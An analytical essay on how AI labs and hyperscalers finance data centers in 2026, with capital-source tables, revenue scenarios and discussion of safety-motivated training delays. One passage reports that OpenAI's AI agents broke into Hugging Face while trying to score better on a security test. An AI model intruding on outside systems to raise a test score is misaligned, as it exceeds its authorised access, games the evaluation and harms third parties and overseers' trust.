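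The projects most likely to fail early are therefore the hardest to protect from a loss of later funding. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare a coal plant, which investors can fund in full because the technology is proven, with a new kind of biofuel refinery, which must pass each test before it gets money for the next. They conclude that very new technologies may need "hot" financial markets to get started, and they expect such markets to produce more failures but also bigger successes.

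An AI data center is more like the coal plant in its technical risk, since companies know how to build one. But it is uncertain whether the lab renting it will earn enough to pay. If funding stops, the owner can sell the building and chips, whereas a startup in the model becomes worthless. Financing risk should therefore threaten labs more than it threatens the owners of the data centers they rent. This is an inference from the model, which Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf did not apply to data centers.

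OpenAI's experience in late 2025 and early 2026 fits the theory fairly well. According to Patel, suppliers refused for about four months to sign computing deals with OpenAI because it did not have the money. Doubt about its finances was keeping OpenAI from getting the capacity it needed to earn more. Investors had also sold shares in Oracle and CoreWeave for fear that OpenAI could not pay those companies. After OpenAI raised its $110 billion in February, the suppliers were willing to sign. The doubt did not become self-fulfilling, largely because Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, which had their own reasons to support OpenAI, supplied the money.

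### Ways to live with the risk

Companies can keep the first phase small. Abilene began with two of its eight buildings, at about a quarter of the total cost. Investors can also limit their early commitment by paying in stages. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately, with an option to invest a further $20 billion that the investment firm InterCapital describes as tied to milestones. Amazon can stop after the first payment if Anthropic disappoints.

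Builders can also pay for buildings before chips. OpenAI's 20-year lease in Ohio covers only buildings, which leaves the chips, the most expensive purchase, for later. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists a similar 20-year lease for Anthropic on about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, which the developer TeraWulf will deliver in 2027 and 2028. A lease that long probably covers only the building. If Anthropic could not pay for chips in 2028, TeraWulf would still have a building that another lab or cloud company could use.

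The right to cancel is another protection, but it can be expensive. Patel estimates that Anthropic's cancellable contracts with SpaceX cost at least $10 billion more per gigawatt per year than five-year contracts. Much of that premium pays for getting capacity at short notice during a shortage, but some may pay for the right to cancel, which moves the financing risk to SpaceX. SpaceX could accept that risk because it had already built the site. A developer that still needed a construction loan probably could not.

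Labs with eager investors can raise more than they need. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf report that when venture capital dried up in 2009, some investors agreed to fund a company only if it took enough money for several years. Anthropic raised money in advance on a far larger scale, and in mid-2026 it still held more than 90 percent of everything it had raised. Because Anthropic already has their money, its investors have largely given up the right to stop funding it, which makes sense only if they think it is unlikely to fail.

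A company that goes public can sell shares to many more investors, and Anthropic's November listing was the largest on record. But a listed lab's share price is public, so doubt about the lab becomes visible within hours. OpenAI chose to wait. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reports that Altman said in September that safety concerns made it an "ill-advised" time to list, and that OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready before 2027. Waiting may be costly, because $35 billion from Amazon reportedly depends partly on a listing.

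### The reported disagreement at OpenAI

In April 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had doubts about the company's contracts. She had told colleagues that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing if revenue did not grow fast enough, according to The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*. The company had missed several monthly revenue targets after losing business customers and programmers to Anthropic. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February, short of the billion OpenAI had aimed for by the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Board members had also begun to question why Altman wanted more computing while growth was slowing (Quartz, 2026).

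Altman and Friar called the report "ridiculous" in a joint statement and said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can." A few days later, Friar said in an interview that OpenAI saw "a vertical wall of demand" and was beating its plan "at the highest level." But she did not claim OpenAI had met every target, and the company declined to give revenue figures, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees 'Vertical Wall of Demand' for Products* (2026).

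Rolfes (2026), in *OpenAI*, a note for PitchBook, treated the denial as evidence that the report was true, arguing that healthy companies do not need to say in public that their leaders agree. This is weak evidence, because executives would also deny a false report. The executives' statement and the report are also partly compatible, since a finance chief can want as much computing as the company can afford and still worry about how much that is.

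Rolfes' main argument is that slower growth is more dangerous for OpenAI than for an ordinary company, because OpenAI's obligations are fixed and its revenue is not. But Rolfes' $1.15 trillion total for those obligations overstates how much is fixed. It seems to include $100 billion for Nvidia, whose letter of intent never became a binding contract. Rolfes also estimated OpenAI's 2027 net revenue at $53 billion, less than the average annual bill of $60 billion from Oracle alone. That estimate now looks low, since OpenAI's revenue run rate had reached $50 billion by autumn 2026.

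The worry attributed to Friar seemed too pessimistic in September, when GPT-6 lifted sales, but reasonable again in December, after two months of flat revenue. OpenAI signed its Ohio lease between those months, so any doubts inside the company did not stop it from making new commitments.

### Why Anthropic bought cautiously and then ran short

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the case for caution on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Because data centers take a year or two to arrange, Anthropic would have to order the computing for $1 trillion in revenue almost immediately. At $1 trillion a year for five years, that order would total $5 trillion.

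Amodei said that if Anthropic bought compute on the expectation of $1 trillion in annual revenue, it would go bankrupt if revenue reached only $800 billion, or if it reached $1 trillion later than expected. Anthropic therefore bought enough compute for strong growth, but not enough for revenue to keep growing tenfold each year. Amodei thought that some competitors did not really understand the risks they were taking.

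This argument assumes that investors would refuse to cover the gap. A company with $800 billion of revenue and fast growth might well be able to borrow $200 billion. But a lab that misses its forecast needs outside money just when investors have a new reason to doubt it. Amodei's fear of bankruptcy is thus partly a fear that the lab could not raise that money.

He also explained why a large profit can be a sign that a lab ordered too little computing. In his simplified example, a lab spends $100 billion a year on computing, half for research and half to serve customers. The customers pay $150 billion, so the lab makes a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower than expected, more computing is available for research but the profit disappears. If demand is higher, serving customers takes capacity away from research and profit rises.

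Demand soon exceeded what Anthropic had planned for. According to a summary by CEO Interviews, Amodei later said that Anthropic had grown more than threefold in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that would mean about eightyfold growth in a year. Patel thought Amodei had made a serious mistake, because Anthropic now had to take capacity from suppliers it would once have avoided or share revenue with cloud companies that served its models. Even so, Patel expected Anthropic to end the year with nearly as much computing capacity as OpenAI.

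Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. Its total computing bill rose by only about $4.3 billion from the previous quarter, so some of the $5 billion probably pays for later months. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The loss also reflects a $2 billion charge for matching donations, without which Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion.

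The share of revenue spent on computing, which rose from 48 to 58 percent, is a better measure of the damage. At the old share, the third-quarter computing bill would have been about $1.7 billion lower. That figure excludes sales Anthropic lost for lack of capacity, which nobody outside the company can estimate well. For comparison, one unneeded gigawatt on a five-year contract costs at least $50 billion unless the lab can rent it to someone else.

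Amodei was also right not to count on the full tenfold growth. By November 2026, Anthropic's run rate was $67 billion, about a third below the $100 billion that tenfold growth would have produced by the end of the year. But Anthropic did not stay cautious. Its purchase commitments, not counting leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion in early November. In April, Rolfes had estimated its obligations at about a twelfth of OpenAI's, but by December the two companies' totals were similar.

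### Whether building too little is the worse mistake

Hyperscalers usually defend their spending by arguing that building too little is riskier than building too much. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater, because Google could use spare capacity in its other businesses.

Prices since then have mostly supported Pichai's view. Patel reports that some AI labs agreed in early 2026 to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for H100 chips on two- or three-year contracts, compared with about $2 in 2024. Old chips normally get cheaper as faster ones arrive, but better models made each chip more useful, and nobody could build enough new ones. Companies that had bought early could charge more for computing power, or pay less for it than their competitors.

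But these prices come from a shortage, which makes underinvesting look like a worse mistake than overinvesting. Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026), a column by someone who works with large companies, describes many of them as still using AI for basic tasks that older models handle well. If these companies adopt AI more slowly than labs expect, capacity ordered in 2026 could sit idle in 2028.

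Simple arithmetic shows what the argument depends on. Renting another gigawatt pays on average if:

chance of needing it > yearly rent / yearly revenue it would support

Patel estimated in early 2026 that Anthropic would need four more gigawatts to add $60 billion of revenue, or $15 billion per gigawatt. If a gigawatt rents for $10 billion, it is worth ordering only if the chance of needing it is above 67 percent. In Amodei's example, each dollar spent on computing for customers brings in three dollars, so $10 billion of rent would support $30 billion of revenue, and the required chance would fall to 33 percent.

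By this test, Amodei's own numbers support buying aggressively. He would presumably answer that a lab cannot rely on the average outcome. Weak demand would affect every gigawatt at once, and a bankrupt lab would not benefit from the years in which the purchases would have been profitable. Google could survive the same mistake with lower profits. Pichai's argument is therefore sound for a company with large profits from other businesses, but much weaker for a lab or for a builder that has borrowed against a lab's rent.

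### Whether fixed payments make it harder to slow down

Large commitments could also affect safety, because a lab that owes tens of billions of dollars a year has a reason to keep releasing models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that slower growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A long delay in releasing new models would reduce revenue while most of the bills stayed the same.

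In September 2026, Amodei nevertheless called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI was improving faster than developers could make it safe, partly because it had begun to help build its successors. The essay committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whatever other labs did, but left limits on the pace of progress to agreements among companies and governments.

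Mowshowitz, too, reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down alone. He says Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to automate its own research. This suggests that competition is the main obstacle to slowing down. A lab that fell behind would lose customers even if it had no fixed payments, though such payments make those losses more dangerous.

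A pause in OpenAI's model training suggests that the payments do not prevent a short delay. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score better on a security test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company paused even though it had large commitments and depended heavily on future investors.

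Then on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, or how well its behavior matches what people intend. It was not responding to a particular incident, and it would wait longer if necessary. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop more capable ones. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

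Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day despite the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that index funds had to buy the stock the same day, and that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus. It adds that no outsider can check the original schedule, and that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The episode is therefore good evidence that a lab can postpone a training run, but not that it could hold back a finished model that customers were waiting for.

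Anthropic did that too when it held back its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Its revenue still grew quickly during that period, which made the sacrifice easier.

#### What a delay costs

A delay in training does not leave the chips idle. While demand exceeds capacity, Anthropic can use them to serve customers, so the delay may even raise revenue at first. The cost comes later, when the new model arrives late. Suppose all of Anthropic's growth depended on new models and a six-week delay pushed the whole growth path back by six weeks. At 47 percent growth a quarter, revenue would then be about 16 percent lower than planned:

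1 − 1.47^(−6/13) ≈ 0.16

At the third quarter's level, that is about $2.8 billion a quarter. The true cost is probably lower, because existing models would still attract new customers. Anthropic could cover the loss from its reserves.

A pause of a year would be much harder. Anthropic could pay its bills for several years if revenue stopped growing, but customers can leave with little notice, and many would probably move to a rival that had kept improving its models. OpenAI would have less time because it depends more on money it has yet to raise, and investors who expected a long pause might refuse to provide it. If this is right, labs that have secured less money are less free to slow down. No lab is publicly known to have released a model early because of its computing bills, so this is an inference from the labs' finances.

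According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has proposed a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The law would reduce the fear of losing customers to a faster US rival, but not to a Chinese one. The labs would still owe rent while they waited. For Anthropic, 90 days of payments in the year to September 2027 come to about $17 billion. Anthropic could cover much of that by using the chips to serve customers, as long as demand remained high.

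## How large clusters can grow on the money available

Even if nobody slows the labs down for safety reasons, their clusters can keep growing at the 2026 rate only if the supply of capital grows too. Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will each end 2026 with more than 5 gigawatts, about two and a half times what they had at the start of the year. If both grew at the same rate in 2027, they would together add 15 gigawatts, which would cost $660 billion to $750 billion at $44 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. Another year of growth at that rate, in 2028, would add 37.5 gigawatts and cost $1.7 trillion to $1.9 trillion.

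Published plans imply slower growth than Patel forecasts. *Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026) cites a projection that Anthropic will have 9.5 gigawatts in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. OpenAI told investors in April that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* (龙). If OpenAI grows toward that target at a steady rate, it will have about 8 gigawatts at the end of 2027, and the two labs together will add roughly 7 that year. Patel expects them to add about three times as much, because he thinks the world will add 50 gigawatts in 2027 and the two labs will take 40 to 50 percent of it.

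### The sources of capital

The largest source of money is the cash that hyperscalers earn from their existing businesses. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta had capital expenditure of $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Their combined free cash flow was about minus $26 billion, so their operations brought in roughly $180 billion, an annual rate of a little over $700 billion. The true operating cash flow is slightly lower, because Microsoft's capital expenditure includes some leases.

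| Source | 2026 figure ($bn) | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash of the four hyperscalers | About 700 | They already spend nearly all of it on construction |
| Hyperscaler bonds | Over 305 | Already about 8 percent of bonds from companies with good credit |
| Direct-lending funds, a large part of private credit | About 170 | They lend to every industry |
| Private rounds at OpenAI and Anthropic | 193 | At least 60 came from the labs' own suppliers |
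| Shares sold on the stock market | About 155 | Covers only Anthropic, Alphabet and Oracle |
| Governments and sovereign funds | 33 | Covers only Japan's pledge for the Ohio gas plant |

The bond figure is a Bank of England estimate reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The private credit figure is scaled up from $129 billion, the amount direct-lending funds raised in nine months according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*. The figure for private rounds excludes Amazon's conditional $35 billion. Sovereign funds are the hardest source to count because the figure for private rounds already includes any money they put into the labs' rounds.

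The rows add up to about $1.55 trillion. The real total is lower because some money is counted twice. For example, Amazon's investment in OpenAI appears both as Amazon's operating cash and as part of OpenAI's round. Repeating the labs' 2026 growth in 2027 would take almost half of the total, and repeating it again in 2028 would take more than the entire total.

New sources of funding may appear. Reuters' *Private credit roundup* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced financing platforms with six large financial institutions in August. The platforms are meant to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors, and Nvidia may guarantee up to $125 billion of it, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion*. At $40 billion per gigawatt for Vera Rubin chips, $500 billion would equip about 12 gigawatts. But the agreements are preliminary, like Nvidia's earlier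 letter of intent with OpenAI.

### Paying from profits, and still borrowing

Alphabet plans $195 billion to $205 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion in the third quarter and its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Cash from operations therefore covered a little over four-fifths of its capital spending. A $5.2 billion European fine made the quarter look worse than usual (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*), but Alphabet would still have been almost $4 billion short without it.

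Alphabet had already turned to outside investors in June, when it announced an $84.75 billion share sale, according to FactSet (2026). About $45 billion of that was for general purposes such as AI spending, and most of the rest was to cover taxes on employees' shares. Alphabet has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, slightly more than Anthropic's total commitments. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12 percent after its third-quarter results, the largest one-day drop since it went public.

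Among the other hyperscalers, Amazon's free cash flow was minus $33.5 billion in the quarter and minus $42.4 billion over twelve months. Meta's was slightly negative, and only Microsoft's was comfortably positive, at $18.6 billion. The four companies together had $62 billion left after capital spending in the twelve months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. By FactSet's count, which also includes Oracle, new debt rose from 9 percent of capital spending in fiscal 2024 to 32 percent by mid-2026.

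S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Hyperscalers therefore no longer fund construction entirely from profits. Unlike the labs, they can borrow cheaply and stop building when they like. Four of the five companies FactSet studied owe about one year's operating earnings or less, and if they stopped building, their cash flow would turn strongly positive within months.

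A lab that stopped ordering new compute would still owe rent on what it had already ordered. In July, OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). It has raised $98 billion of that without known conditions, so its plan leaves about $180 billion still to raise. Its compute budget also grew from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, although the July figure may cover more kinds of infrastructure.

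CoreWeave has neither a hyperscaler's profits nor a lab's appeal to shareholders. In October, yields on some of its bonds reached 15 to 16 percent, KSL reports. A $44 billion site funded entirely by debt would owe about $4.3 billion more interest a year at 15 percent than at the 5.2 percent Alphabet paid in August. That difference is more than two-fifths of the site's rent at $10 billion per gigawatt. CoreWeave can probably borrow at lower rates than these when it offers chips and a customer contract as security, but a builder that had to pay 15 percent could not compete with Alphabet for long.

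### Forecasts in which money is the limit

One way to forecast where money runs out is to convert the growth of training runs into dollars. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites Epoch AI's estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models grows about five times a year, while each dollar buys 49 percent more chip performance annually. Training runs have also become about 1.5 times longer each year. The cost of the cluster needed for the largest run therefore grows by:

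5 / (1.49 × 1.5) ≈ 2.2 times a year

Patel says Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts for about two months to pretrain its Mythos model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A 200-megawatt site costs about $9 billion. If the cost of the cluster for one run grows by a factor of 2.2 a year from early 2026, it would reach about $100 billion in early 2029 and $220 billion a year later, which is more than Alphabet's capital budget for 2026. That rate assumes that runs keep getting longer, which cannot continue because each run would take ten months by 2030. If runs stay at two months, the cost grows by a factor of 3.4 a year and passes $300 billion in early 2029.

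On this method, money limits the largest training run in 2029 or 2030. A lab could exceed that limit for a while by using chips it already has. A lab with 5 gigawatts has 25 times the power that Mythos needed, enough for training runs to grow fivefold a year for two years without buying more chips. To use all that power for one run, it would have to link distant sites and take chips away from customers and researchers, so few labs would do it.

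A second method is the rule of thumb that investors supply 2.5 times a lab's yearly revenue. This fit OpenAI well in 2026, when it raised $98 billion, or 2.7 times its revenue of around $36 billion. OpenAI expects $105 billion of revenue in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), so the rule predicts that it could raise about $260 billion. That looks doubtful, because OpenAI has just reduced its latest round to $20 billion or less. It also may not need that much, since it expects to burn $40 billion in 2027.

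Epoch AI took a third approach in 2024, when it studied how large training runs could physically get by 2030. It found that power and chip supply would permit runs about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, but left open whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, assumed they would. Its fictional leading lab had spent $100 billion and had 2 gigawatts of capacity by late 2025, and was building enough to at least double that capacity during 2026. OpenAI's actual capacity has kept pace with the scenario so far.

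Patel puts the limit at about 2028, earlier than the first method's estimate. In his firm's model, companies worldwide make $11 trillion of capital expenditure from 2024 to 2029, paying $6 trillion from cash and borrowing $5 trillion. He expects that much borrowing to raise interest rates for everyone, perhaps from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent for a company like Meta, though he admits this number is a guess. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gives the idea some support, saying that AI investment may already be raising real interest rates around the world.

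The $5 trillion would require a large increase in lending. Goldman Sachs counted $322 billion of AI-related debt issued in 2025. Morgan Stanley counted $466 billion in the first nine months of 2026, a pace of about $620 billion a year. Subtracting the 2025 total and a full year at the 2026 pace leaves around $4 trillion to borrow from 2027 to 2029, or more than twice the 2026 pace each year.

But forecasts that assume today's cash limits spending have been much too low. In December 2025, Fortune reported a forecast that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure would reach $632 billion by 2029. Four of them will spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, passing the forecast three years early, partly because they were willing to borrow. Bank of America now forecasts spending of up to $1.16 trillion in 2027 and a cash shortfall of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili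 record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

### Whether money or equipment is scarcer

If equipment and power are the tighter limit, companies should have money they can't spend. This happened to Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, when it spent about $45 billion instead of the planned $50 billion because other companies delivered data center capacity late. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that both companies have looked for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects are behind schedule. *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Musk has named power, cooling and electrical equipment as the constraints on SpaceX's expansion.

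Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) finds that only 5.9 to 9.6 of the 15 gigawatts Anthropic has contracted are tied to specific sites. A gigawatt that has no site in late 2026 will probably not run at full capacity before the middle of 2029, because sites take a long time to build and fill.

Delay is expensive for a lab with waiting customers. Parekh describes a Louisiana campus with 245 megawatts of usable computing, where opening a month early could bring Anthropic $1.3 billion of revenue for about $200 million of rent. That estimate assumes all the chips serve customers, which is unlikely given how much computing Anthropic uses for research. If only a third of them did, the extra revenue would still be about twice the rent.

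Money can relieve some of these shortages. Cybernews' *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic took over another company's commitments for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators for $3.4 billion. That is $2 billion per gigawatt, less than 5 percent of the cost of a site. A lab that can pay for the rest of the site can usually outbid another buyer for generators, but this moves the shortage to that buyer unless manufacturers make more.

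Shortages of memory and chips take longer to fix. FactSet attributes part of the rise in hyperscalers' spending to memory prices, so some of the record spending goes toward higher prices for the same capacity. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Dylan Patel, estimated that about $6 billion of chip factories could produce a gigawatt of chips every year, far less than the $44 billion cost of using that gigawatt once. Dylan Patel replied that suppliers far down the supply chain, such as the company that makes mirrors for chipmaking machines, respond slowly to demand. He doubted that anyone would pay them to expand much faster before 2029, because capital is scarce too.

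Lenders have become choosier. A credit strategist told Reuters in the KSL report that investors prefer projects close to completion and demand more interest for the others. Direct lending volume fell 28 percent in the third quarter from a year earlier. Carlyle, an investment firm, estimates that the AI buildout may need about $1 trillion from private credit, more than half of what the industry manages. The Bank of England found that some private credit funds have started to turn down data center deals, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

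In late 2026, equipment and power limit companies with good credit, and money limits the others. These limits also affect each other. After the November elections, investors feared that Democrats would restrict data centers, and US shares lost about $2.5 trillion in a day, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. If permits become harder to get, labs will earn revenue later and lenders will see more risk. Patel forecasts that 70 gigawatts will be added worldwide in 2028 and calls 80 the upper bound. Reaching 70 would require both enough equipment and far more borrowing.

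### If revenue keeps growing

The first scenario assumes the labs meet their own revenue forecasts. OpenAI's revenue reaches $105 billion in 2027 and grows steadily to the $350 billion it forecasts for 2030. Anthropic's reaches about $195 billion in 2028, in line with its projection, and then grows at the same rate as OpenAI's. Each lab spends 55 percent of its revenue on computing, the share Anthropic could spend in the third quarter of 2026, and pays $12.5 billion a year per gigawatt.

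OpenAI's capacity grows steadily toward 30 gigawatts at the end of 2030. Until 2028, Anthropic's capacity follows the projection Parekh cites. It then also grows toward 30 gigawatts, because 22V Research (2026) expects Anthropic to have more than 30 by the end of the decade.

| 2027 to 2029 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at the end of 2029 (GW) | 19 | 21 |
| Cost of computing ($bn) | 402 | 470 |
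| Revenue left for computing ($bn) | 273 | 322 |
| Shortfall ($bn) | 129 | 148 |
| Reserves at the end of 2026 ($bn) | 53 | 225 |
| Still to raise ($bn) | 76 | 0 |

OpenAI's reserves here are the $98 billion it raised in 2026 minus the $45 billion it expected to burn, excluding any cash it had before. Anthropic's bill is much larger than its signed contracts require because the plan includes capacity it has not ordered yet.

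Both labs can pay for their plans in this scenario, and OpenAI has to raise less over three years than it raised in 2026 alone. If the calculation is extended to 2030, OpenAI has to raise about $190 billion, close to the $180 billion that its own forecast implies. The companies that build the capacity need far more. Going from 10 gigawatts to 40 costs $1.3 trillion to $1.5 trillion, or up to $500 billion a year. The hyperscalers could cover that with about half of their expected operating cash in 2027 if they built little for themselves, but they will more probably keep borrowing.

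The scenario does not support the much faster growth that Patel considers possible, to a combined 100 gigawatts for the two labs by the end of 2028. He thinks they would have to pay at least $25 billion a year per gigawatt to outbid everyone else for that much. The total would be at least $2.5 trillion a year, or seven times their combined 2028 revenue in this scenario.

### If no new money arrives for a year

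In the second scenario, the labs sell no new shares or bonds in 2027, and the companies building for them get no new loans. Lenders honor the loans they have already signed, and hyperscalers spend only what they earn. Lending resumes in 2028. The labs' revenue grows as before.

Both labs survive the year, and OpenAI has about $13 billion left after burning the $40 billion in cash it expects to. Most of the capacity due in 2027 still opens, because builders have already arranged much of the money. The damage to new capacity comes in 2028, because loans signed in one year tend to pay for equipment that arrives the next, as with Broadcom's October deal.

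The amount of capacity lost depends on how much the labs' suppliers rely on loans. If the suppliers pay for 55 percent of construction from cash, as in Patel's worldwide model, the two labs add about 5 gigawatts in 2028 instead of 10. If every site for the labs needs a new loan, the labs add none.

| End of year | Revenue keeps growing (GW) | No new outside money in 2027 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 17 | 17 |
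| 2028 | 27 | 17 to 23 |
| 2029 | 40 | 31 to 36 |

A one-year halt in funding would delay the labs by between four months and a year if construction returned to its old pace in 2028. It might not, because some builders would have gone bankrupt and equipment makers would have sold builders' places in the queue to other customers.

The losses would fall mainly on sites that have a tenant but no construction loan. Some rows below probably overlap, since Broadcom supplies Google's chips.

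| Planned capacity | Revenue keeps growing | No new outside money in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Last two buildings at Abilene (0.2 GW) | Open by early 2027 | The same |
| Broadcom equipment for Anthropic ($98bn in two deals) | Arrives as planned | Arrives, though some buildings for it may be late |
| Amazon and Google capacity for Anthropic (11 GW) | Opens over several years | Most of it opens, more slowly |
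| Oracle's four newer Stargate sites (5.3 GW) | Full size in late 2028 | First buildings open, and later ones wait if customers stop prepaying |
| First half of the Ohio campus (4.25 GW) | Opens from 2028 to 2030 | At least a year late |
| Milam County (1.2 GW of total power) | Full size in late 2028 | At least a year late |
| SpaceX's expansion (10 GW or more in 2027) | Partly built | Mostly postponed |

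SpaceX's plan looks ambitious. The company has budgeted $278 billion for 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026. At $44 billion per gigawatt, the 2027 budget would buy about 6 gigawatts. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's safest suppliers because they can move money from their own projects to Anthropic's, although they would first have to decide that Anthropic was the better use of it.

Assuming that revenue keeps growing is optimistic, because investors would be most likely to stop lending after a disappointment. If OpenAI's revenue stayed at $50 billion in 2027 instead of doubling, it would have about $30 billion less for computing, and its $53 billion in reserves would run out around October. It would then have to cancel contracts or miss payments just as Oracle's new sites were opening. If Anthropic's revenue stayed flat, it could keep paying for the contracts it has already signed until early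 2030.
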